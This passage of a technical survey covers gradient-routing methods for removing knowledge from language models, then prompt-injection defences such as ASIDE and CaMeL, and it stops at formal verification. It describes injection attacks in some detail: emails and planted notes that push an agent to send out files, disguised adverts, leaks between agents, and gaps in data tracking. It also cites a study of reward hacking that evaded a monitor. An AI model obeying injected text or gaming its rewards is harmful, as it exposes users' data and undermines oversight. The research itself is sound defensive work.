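where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but counts as a fixed number in the backward pass. If $a$ is 3, the next layer receives 3 either way. With $m = 1$, training goes on as usual. With $m = 0$, the gradient stops at this neuron, so the parameters that produced its output learn nothing from the text by that route.

Cloud and colleagues remove a capability by adding neurons to some layers, routing the sensitive text to them during training, and deleting them afterwards. A short round of fine-tuning then repairs the damage. They tested this on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, and tried to remove its ability to predict the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When they labelled every such story, filtering those stories out of the training data made the ability hardest to restore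 by retraining. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

In a model with 700 million parameters, researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons at first raised the loss on both specialist biology papers and ordinary web text, by 1.69 and 1.94 respectively. After the repair and a little retraining on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text.

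Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) explain in *Memorization Sinks* why deletion does so much harm. The general neurons train while the routed neurons are active and come to depend on them. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and they also found that general neurons learn less when routing keeps useful text from them. Later designs differ mainly in how they deal with these two problems.

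### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the dangerous subject. All other parameters are general. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, then treats text in three ways:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | Whole model | Gradients of general parameters set to zero | Reserved |
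| Labelled safe | Reserved parameters set to zero | Ordinary | General |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | Ordinary | Both |

Suppose a text gives one general parameter a gradient of 0.2 and one reserved parameter a gradient of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the text is labelled dangerous, the reserved parameter falls by 0.05 and the general one doesn't change. If the text is unlabelled, both change, with the reserved parameter falling by 0.05 and the general one by 0.02. On safe text, the model practises working without the reserved parameters, which limits co-adaptation. When training ends, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

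This method computes the whole gradient and discards the unwanted part just before the update. Cloud and colleagues' version instead stops the gradient partway through the network, which also changes what earlier layers learn. Shilov and colleagues found that this made training much less efficient.

They tested the method by training a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, then removing its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which sorts whole articles, so a biological passage in an article on medicine was not labelled as biology. They compared the method with two data filters, a weak one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and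 the environment.

Shilov and colleagues report the results as a compute penalty, meaning how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. On biology, where a high penalty is the aim, masking reached 99%, against 95% and 96% for the two filters. On neighbouring subjects, masking's penalty was 38%, between the weak filter's 7% and the strict filter's 67%. On general knowledge, it was about 6% (5% in the appendix's detailed breakdown). The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general knowledge, by the equivalent of 10% to 15% of its computation, because the time saved by filtering went to training on more general text. A developer who chose masking over filtering would therefore lose more on general knowledge than the 6% penalty.

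The team then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

RMU, like circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal signals on the unwanted subject. Recovery after masking took two-thirds as much biology text as the whole dataset held, which was only about 137 million tokens. Masking also somewhat reduced the model's general ability, which could explain part of this resistance. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models stopped early at a similar general loss, masking took about as long to undo as the weak filter. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at the start of recovery,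 though, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been only superficially removed.

Even before its reserved parameters are removed, the model works poorly for the vaccine researcher. Its penalty on biology was 85%, because training let so few parameters learn the subject. A version with more reserved neurons and fewer masked gradients cut this penalty to 30%, and removing the reserved parameters still raised it to 88%.

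### One model with several levels of access

In Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, serving both kinds of user is the main aim. Their design, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds to every layer one small module for each sensitive domain, next to a large shared core. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

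where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is a switch set to 1 or 0. The core's switch is always on.

On a batch of virology text, the program turns on the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the core only with a set probability. On ordinary text, it always updates the core. With another set probability, it also turns on and updates a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without a module.

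The probability of updating the core on sensitive text controls how strictly the model separates its knowledge. In small models, raising it from 0 to 1 improved the permitted domains but made the withheld ones easier too. Roland and colleagues measured both effects with a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and fit a curve $L(s)$ to its loss on one domain after $s$ steps. The inverse, $L^{-1}$, gives the step at which the ordinary model had a given loss. If the model under test has loss $\ell$ and the fully trained ordinary model has loss $\ell_0$, then

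$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_0)}$$

The ratio is 0.4 if the other model is only as good at virology as the ordinary model was at step 8,000 of its 20,000 training steps. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for domains the user is permitted to access and 0 for all others. No method gets near 0, because a model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of the English in one. Raising the core-update probability from 0 to 1 raised the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 for permitted domains and from 0.69 to 0.89 for withheld ones.

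The same small models, with 26 million parameters, allow a comparison of methods. Roland and colleagues trained them on children's stories, with four topics, such as alien encounters, standing in for sensitive domains:

| Method | Ordinary topics | Permitted topic | Withheld topics | Withheld, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
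| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

To build the LoRA adapters, the team trained a model only on ordinary text, froze it, and then trained one adapter for each sensitive topic.

In a more realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a private codebase. GRAM roughly matched separately filtered models on ordinary, permitted and withheld text. Fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of the unlearning method.

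The experiment covered five levels of access: the core alone, or the core with any one of the four domains. Filtering needed five training runs, while GRAM used the computation of one, and this saving would grow with the number of levels. But the adapters also needed only one run's worth of computation, and they matched filtering about as well as GRAM did. The sensitive text made up only 1% of the total and the models saw it in a single pass, so the adapters may do worse with more data. In a further test, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as adapters and the adapters as ordinary modules, and found that the training procedure mattered and the form of the add-on made little difference.

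GRAM did have an advantage when a user needed several domains at once. With all four modules on, it performed as well on virology as with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with all four on. The adapters generally interfered with one another when combined. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so a hospital could have virology without cybersecurity, and a security firm could have the reverse.

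A company could hold one copy of such a model and set the switches for each customer. A jailbreak cannot make the model use a module that the server has left out. The company still has to decide which customers qualify and verify their identities, and anyone who steals the full set of parameters gets every module. For an open-weight release, the developer has to delete any module it wants to withhold, because users could switch it back on.

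### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion and permitting only virology. As the models grew, the compute ratio on withheld domains fell. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the adapters followed the same trend. This is probably because a small model spends most of its training learning general English, which it can learn just as well from ordinary text. A larger model goes on to learn the specialist material, so withholding that material sets it back more.

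Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with size, but this is less impressive than it looks because the simulated attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens for each withheld domain. That is more than a fifth of the domain's text in the smallest model's training data, but only 0.2% in the largest model's. Roland and colleagues say that this budget represents a limited attacker and that one with more data should recover some of the knowledge, as happens with filtered models. Shilov and colleagues ran a much harder test, with 92 million tokens, though on a far smaller model.

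The 5-billion-parameter model also did better on virology than the trend predicts, seemingly because of a change in the training code. Training a large model often involves adding up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM runs, every small batch in such a group followed the same routing rule. This limited how well the modules learned, so the team compensated by showing the model sensitive text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they mixed rules within a group and kept each module's gradients separate, but still used the extra sensitive text. A test at 200 million parameters supports this explanation, since the new code alone raised the ratio on permitted domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed it on withheld ones. But Roland and colleagues did not rerun the largest model, and their estimate of the value it should have had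 is a guess. They also trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so chance differences are hard to rule out.

### Does unlabelled text find its own way?

The strongest argument for gradient routing over filtering is that it removes withheld domains more effectively when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues tested this by hiding half the labels when training models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and the adapters treated unlabelled virology papers as ordinary text, while GRAM turned on and updated every part of the model for unlabelled text. With all four domains then withheld, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters (lower is better on withheld domains). On ordinary text, GRAM scored 0.96, against 0.99 for filtering. To get this result, the team had to shrink the core slightly and make the modules much smaller,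 so the design differed slightly from that of the main experiment.

Cloud and colleagues call the proposed explanation absorption. Training on labelled virology papers first builds features in the virology module that help predict virology text. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, those features are active and already predict part of the text, which leaves less error for the core to learn from. Training on that paper therefore mostly strengthens the module's features instead of creating new ones elsewhere.

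Cloud and colleagues found an early hint of this effect when they routed the word "California" to a single number in each of a model's internal vectors. That number also became linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect more directly in models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The share that leaked was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

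Gradients from unlabelled Spanish text also produced much larger relative changes in the reserved parameters than gradients from English text did, as absorption predicts. In the general parameters, the two languages produced changes of similar size, which fits the theory less well.

The most recent study, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), used routing to confine cheating, instead of knowledge, to a removable part of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The method often removed kinds of cheating that the monitor could not detect, but Ward, Hu and colleagues describe their evidence that absorption caused this as weak. In exploratory runs, gradient sizes differed less between the two parts of the model than Shilov and colleagues had reported. Another possible explanation is that once the removable part has made cheating likely,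 further examples of it produce only small updates throughout the model.

It is fairly well established that routing copes better than filtering when labels are missing, but the reason is not. Alex Cloud is an author of all four papers, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable. In the tests with stories and dual-use papers, the missing labels were a random sample, whereas a real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, which may be the least like what the module has learned.

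### Tangled knowledge

No training rule can separate abilities that are largely the same. Much of the biology a model needs to help with a vaccine would also help with a weapon, so a developer has to choose whether to put that shared knowledge inside the removable virology module or outside it. Roland and colleagues say this limits any method that removes capabilities. Shilov and colleagues add that their method, like filtering, is probably vulnerable to dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

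Both teams measured how well their models predict text, not whether they can answer questions or plan an experiment. Prediction loss usually tracks such abilities, but a developer cannot tell from a modest rise in loss on virology papers what a user can no longer do with the model. Neither team tested whether the separation persists after post-training.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these gaps with a method called REX. It works on already trained models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many small networks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX finds the experts that dangerous text uses more than general text does, copies them, and weakens the originals. In further training, dangerous text updates only the copies and general text updates only the original experts, while extra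 loss terms train the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts. Some dangerous knowledge remains after the developer deletes the copies, so REX finishes with a light round of RMU.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, deletion lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues then gave the model 250 million tokens of standard post-training, which raised its WMDP score from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best unlearning method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. O'Brien and colleagues' trick of always choosing the longest answer scores higher than 42.8%.

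This is the best evidence so far that separation can work in a large, modern model. However, REX reattaches the removable experts before post-training so that they can take up any dangerous knowledge the new data brings back, then deletes them again before release. The result shows that a developer can finish training the model safely, but not how much dangerous knowledge the released version would regain if someone fine-tuned it on virology papers without those experts in place.

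### Letting a data owner withdraw

The same structure can separate data by owner instead of by how dangerous it is. A newspaper might want to let an AI developer use its archive for a few years without handing over the text, and to have its contribution removed from the model when the licence ends. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), each owner trains a removable expert on its own computers.

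Everyone starts from the same public 7-billion-parameter model. The newspaper copies the model's feedforward networks, the part of each layer that transforms each vector separately, and trains this copy, its expert, on its archive alongside the frozen original. It also trains a short list of numbers that the router uses to judge which tokens suit the expert. The developer then collects the experts and stacks their lists to form the router. Because every expert was trained alongside the same frozen model, the experts work tolerably well with one another even though they were never trained together.

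Shi and colleagues combined the public model with seven experts, for subjects such as news, mathematics and code, into a model with 37 billion parameters. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. They report a 41% improvement, although these averages imply 24%. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four experts averaged 47.8. A model trained normally on all the data pooled together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

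To withdraw, the newspaper asks the developer to delete its expert and its row of the router. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at other tasks. Deletion gives a stronger guarantee than unlearning does, because no gradient from the archive ever reached the remaining parameters. However, the archive can have a slight influence on the other rows through an optional step that tunes the whole router on public documents chosen to resemble each owner's data. The developer can eliminate this influence by skipping that step or by repeating it after a withdrawal.

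Withdrawing an expert removes it only from that copy of the model, so other people can keep the expert if the developer has published the parameters. Articles that readers pasted into an online forum may also remain in the public model or in another owner's expert. Only a whole dataset can be withdrawn, so if one patient asks a hospital to remove her records, the hospital has to retrain its expert without them.

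Training data can also be extracted from a model that includes the expert, even if the data's owner never shares it. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document, and had it generate ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was nearly identical to the original. The rate was 1.6% for a model trained only on the mathematics data, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, and 0.1% for a public model that had never seen the data, presumably because some passages are easy to predict. For private or sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

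### Collecting memorised passages

Ghosal and colleagues apply the idea to single documents. A developer may want a model to learn from good text that appears many times in its training data without reciting it. Giving each document its own module would be impractical, so their method, memorisation sinks, shares a pool of removable neurons, called sinks, among all the documents. In their first experiments, 70% of the neurons in each feedforward network were general and 30% were sinks. Each document has an identification number that determines its sinks, so the same sinks are active every time the model trains on it. After training, the developer removes all the sinks.

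At first, the general neurons memorise some of a repeated document. But they also train on all the other documents, and those updates overwrite details specific to one document, while general patterns in the language recur and are reinforced. Each sink neuron is active for fewer documents, so the details last longer there. Once the sinks can reproduce a passage, the loss on it is low, which leaves little training signal for the general neurons to learn it again. The active sinks vary from one document to the next, so the rest of the network cannot depend on any particular one.

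The team tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text with some repeated children's stories. An ordinary model predicts the repeated stories far better than new ones, and the gap measures how much it has memorised. Removing the sinks closed at least half of that gap. Without the sinks, the models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models that had seen the repetitions, and at least as well as models that had seen each story only once.

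The method requires developers to recognise when two documents are the same. In small-scale tests it still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong number, but much less well at 50%. Near copies, such as a news agency story that forty papers have each edited slightly, could therefore be a problem. The method might complement differential privacy, whose guarantee is weakest for repeated text. But sinks offer no guarantee of their own. Ghosal and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted the repeated stories, and left to later work the question of whether a determined attacker could still extract them.

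## Separating instructions from untrusted data

In a prompt injection attack, text that a model should treat as data contains instructions, and the model follows them. For example, an email can cause a model that reads it to send the user's private files to a stranger. A model that lacks hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge of virology, can still be vulnerable to this attack.

### Why a model may obey an email

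Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a colleague's email, and the email ends with "Please reply in rhyme". The assistant may well write the summary in rhyme, though the user didn't want that. This can happen because the software joins the request and the email into one sequence of tokens. Each token enters the model's first layer as a vector, called its embedding, and the embedding of "reply" is the same whoever wrote the word. The model therefore has to work out from context which sentences are requests from its user.

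Developers usually put special tokens around the email and add a note that the text between them is data. This helps, but the model follows the markers only because it was trained to, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that attackers can trick even models fine-tuned on such markers into following instructions.

### ASIDE: a second embedding for every word

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, built the distinction into the embeddings. A token in the instructions keeps its usual embedding. For a token in the data, the program rotates the embedding by 90 degrees, which only requires taking its numbers two at a time, swapping them and changing one sign:

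$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$$

If the embedding of "reply" begins (3, 1), its data version begins (−1, 3), which has the same length but is at right angles to the original. This rotation adds no parameters, whereas a separate table of data embeddings would double the embedding parameters.

The application decides which text to rotate. An email program, for example, labels the user's request as instructions and every email as data, and nothing written in an email can change its label. The developer then fine-tunes the model to teach it what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions, inputs and answers, none of them attacks. Fine-tuning each model took at most three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

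The SEP test measures how well a model separates instructions from data, using 9,160 pairs of the two. The tester adds an unrelated request, called a probe, to the instructions in one run and to the data in another. The separation score counts only the probes that the model carries out when they are in the instructions. It is the share of those probes that the model ignores when they are in the data.

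ASIDE raised this score in all six models tested, by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. For Qwen3 8B, for example, the score rose from 45.3% to 71.4%. The comparison models had the same fine-tuning, plus special tokens and a note explaining which text was data, so the gain is beyond what the usual markers provide.

The table shows, in percentages, how often each model carried out instructions in the SEP test (higher is better) and how often two kinds of injection succeeded (lower is better). BIPIA hides instructions in emails, web pages and tables, and StruQ adds a request to print a certain word.

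| Model | Instructions followed, ordinary | Instructions followed, ASIDE | BIPIA, ordinary | BIPIA, ASIDE | StruQ, ordinary | StruQ, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.8 | 39.1 | 19.0 | 4.8 | 44.3 | 43.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.3 | 61.9 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 45.3 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 63.0 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 72.6 | 18.3 | 14.5 | 60.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.9 | 66.3 | 10.2 | 2.8 | 47.0 | 8.1 |
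| Mistral 7B | 45.0 | 25.3 | 11.1 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 9.6 |

Injections succeeded less often in every row, though on StruQ two of the Llama models hardly changed. Mistral has the lowest BIPIA rate, but it also stopped following many legitimate instructions, and a model that follows fewer instructions will follow fewer injected ones. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop in usefulness to a brittle measure, since its score on AlpacaEval, another test of usefulness, rose slightly. They say usefulness stayed stable for every model except Mistral, but Llama 3.1 also lost 7 points.

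These tests used fixed attacks from existing benchmarks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such tests often make defences look much better than they are. One injection detector stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but let through 28% once a second model rewrote the attacks, guided only by which earlier versions had worked. Zverev and colleagues did not test ASIDE against attacks rewritten this way, and they studied only single exchanges, whereas an agent may read dozens of documents during a task.

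### Role embeddings and ranked instructions

An earlier design, ISE, marks roles by adding a learned vector to each token's embedding. In Zverev and colleagues' tests, ISE did not consistently improve separation and barely changed the average success rate of hidden instructions. They also trained small classifiers on the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instructions from data. With either design, the classifiers were always right just after the embedding step. In later layers, accuracy fell to about the level of an ordinary model with ISE but stayed higher with ASIDE. ASIDE's rotation also affected behavior, as the model carried out almost twice as many of the test instructions in the data when the team left their embeddings unrotated.

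A more common approach leaves the architecture alone and trains the model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and both above anything in a document. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to follow its developer's instructions cut the success rate of injections from 4.2% to 0.9% on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. A second round of training cut it to zero. The model also completed more of its users' tasks than before. These figures aren't comparable with ASIDE's because the tests differ. A developer could use both methods in one model.

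### The argument that perfect prevention is impossible

Neither method comes with a guarantee, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that none is possible for models of the usual design. They consider a trusted prompt $s$ followed by untrusted text $u$, and look only at the model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. Let $C(s, u)$ be the probabilities of these decisions. The model has what they call semantic-faithful control if, whenever $u$ and $u'$ have the same meaning,

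$$C(s, u) = C(s, u')$$

An email and its French translation should therefore lead to the same tool calls. The argument applies to models that process trusted and untrusted text together, have no unchangeable record of which is which, and base control decisions on the result.

The proof has three steps. The first concerns how well anything inside the model could tell the source of a vector. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

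$$P_e = \frac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of vector: 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a distance of 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. At the embedding step some overlap is certain, because instructions and data share words. Pant and colleagues found that between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts, depending on the tokenizer, also occur in users' messages. For deeper layers they have to assume an overlap. They offer measurements from Llama 3.1 8B in support, but the statistic they used can take the same values for distributions that don't overlap at all.

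Second, attention carries information from the untrusted text to the positions where the model makes its decisions. Without this, the model couldn't answer questions about an email. Third, any meaning can be worded or encoded in endlessly many ways, and training covers only a finite number of them, so good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

The third step is sound, but it would apply to almost anything a neural network learns from examples. The proof then concludes that the model must fail on some pair of texts. This doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee, since a model might happen to treat every wording alike. The definition also suits prompt injection poorly, because a model that sent out the user's files whenever an email asked it to, in any language or encoding, would satisfy it.

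Pant and colleagues exempt ASIDE, describing it as exactly the kind of separation their result shows is needed. This seems too generous by their own criteria. They require a label that survives every layer and that attention cannot alter, but ASIDE rotates only the input, and all the vectors then mix as usual. The rotation blocks the first step of their argument at the embedding stage, since the same word now has two vectors. The second and third steps still apply, and the remaining successful injections in the table are what one would expect from a signal the model has merely learned to use.

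The argument hardly applies to partial protection, because it sets no minimum on how often attacks succeed. Pant and colleagues themselves say that imperfect defences are worth having. In their small experiment, two ordinary models refused all five injected requests.

Two other impossibility results have similar limits. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns programs that rewrite prompts before they reach the model. If such a program's output varies smoothly with the prompt and it leaves safe prompts unchanged, it must also leave some borderline prompts unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover programs that can reject prompts. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves that an agent cannot always act correctly if a legitimate case and an attack look identical to it. For instance, an email saying that the manager has approved a payment might be true or forged. Checking with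 the manager through a trusted channel removes the problem.

Pant and colleagues' theorem also leaves out systems in which something other than the model authorises each tool call.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Simon Willison's proposal, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), to divide an assistant between two models. The planner sees the user's request and can trigger tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a reader that has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan and tracks where every value came from.

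Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the notes of the meeting contain both its title and Bob's address. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses this case, which comes from the CaMeL paper. From the request alone, the planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps like these:

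| Step | Carried out by | Sources recorded for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the meeting notes | File tool | Notes |
| Find Bob's address in them | Reader | Notes |
| Find the document's title in them | Reader | Notes |
| Fetch the document with that title | File tool | Notes, user's drive |
| Send the document to the address | Email tool, after a policy check | – |

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the system to send every file on the drive to another address. The planner wrote the program before any model read the notes, so the attack can't add a step. At worst, the reader returns a wrong title or address. In Willison's original design, a wrong address would be enough to send the document to the attacker.

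CaMeL's interpreter tags each value with its sources and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a Python function that receives a proposed tool call, including its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". An email policy might require that the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. An attacker lacks that permission, so the interpreter blocks an email addressed to them or asks the user to approve it. The user may also be asked to approve a legitimate email if its recipient lacks permission.

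The models can be ordinary because the system around them provides the protection. Anyone who runs the same models without the interpreter loses that protection.

### How CaMeL performs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo combines 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel with attacks hidden in what the tools return. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models, and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI, which also separates planning from reading. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, and the table leaves them out.

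| System | Model | Tasks solved without attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

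Most of the protection comes from planning first. In about two-thirds of the banking cases, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call. Policies stopped the few attacks that remained, but nearly halved the number of tasks solved. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across the whole benchmark. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a rival system, solved 59 and let a few attacks through.

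In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compare CaMeL with no defence. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under one coordinator and ran 949 attacked cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, even though the team used no policies. Without CaMeL, the success rate was 36.1% on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and zero on GPT-5.5. The team warns that this result does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, because attacks adapted to the model have beaten every frontier model tested.

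On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planner has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen, and models that are better at programming do this better. The planner also needs the format of each tool's results, which neither benchmark's original tool descriptions specify. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

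### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL fixes the possible steps in advance, but false data can still affect which of them run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner must prepare for every screen it might meet, so its plans contain about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker can't add an action to the plan, but can make an advert look like a cookie notice. If the model that reads the screen mistakes it for one, the plan clicks on the advert. Policies help little here because the position of a click doesn't show what it will do.

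Some user requests let a document's contents determine what the agent does. Both of the attacks that succeeded against RANDORI involved a request to pay a bill as described in a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude such cases from the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. In another task, a user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. With policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that could call any tool named in the file, which restored all the freedom that planning in advance had taken from the attacker. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks were much more successful when the user let the agent choose its actions based on whatever it read.

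CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Suppose a plan sets a flag to "rich", changes it to "poor" if the account balance is low, and sends an email if the flag is still "rich". CaMeL marks the flag as depending on the secret balance only if the change happens. When the balance is high, the flag doesn't change, so CaMeL treats it as public, and the email reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found this leak and others, including one in which untrusted text became trusted when a program inserted it into a longer string. A computer-checked proof shows that their own interpreter rules out this class of error.

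Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a team of them. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a coordinator asked one agent for a list of job applicants and passed a summary to a second agent to send to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL. The coordinator's planner was never shown the attacker's text in the database, but its program pasted the summary into the second agent's instructions. The second agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends data between agents separately from instructions, and the interpreter enforces the separation. No attack succeeded against it with any of the five models, but it lowered the task success rate on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

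### The burden of writing policies

Someone has to write the rules for which tool calls to allow and update them as tools and staff change, a burden that Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. Strict rules also produce many approval requests, and Willison worries that people who see too many requests will start agreeing to everything.

Security policies also reduce the number of tasks that systems other than CaMeL can complete. TypeGuard, a 2026 system that enforces comparable rules through a programming language's type checker, solved 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL solved 7 with policies. Many of these tasks require sending information where any sensible policy would forbid it. RANDORI avoids much of the loss by letting its planner approve particular uses of untrusted data before an attacker can influence the planner. Using MiMo-v2.5, RANDORI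 solved 31 tasks with these approvals and 26 without them. But each approval also gives attackers a possible way in, and both successful attacks on RANDORI exploited one.

CaMeL's policies also check each tool call separately. A security team might want a rule that an agent must close every incident ticket it opens, or pass it to a person, before finishing, and no check on a single call can express that. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT examines the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan could break a rule, the planner gets an example of a violation and tries again, which avoids discovering the problem halfway through. CaMeLoT can also draft rules from a description in ordinary language, but someone still has to check that the draft matches what the security team intended.

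## Proving that a system stays within set limits

Before any tool runs, CaMeLoT can show that one plan breaks no rule. Other researchers want proofs that cover everything a neural network, an agent or a whole system might do. Such a proof has three parts. The specification states what must never happen, such as a robot hitting a wall. The model describes the inputs the system may receive or how the world responds to its actions, such as how quickly the robot can brake. The verifier is a method, usually a program, for proving that the specification holds in every case the model allows.

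A proof covers cases that nobody has tried, whereas the held-out fairness tests accept a small chance of error. But the proof gives no assurance about cases outside the mathematical model it relies on. A few ranges of numbers can describe the inputs to a small network, but a model for an AI that runs a hospital would have to include the staff and the patients.

### Bounds on what a network can output

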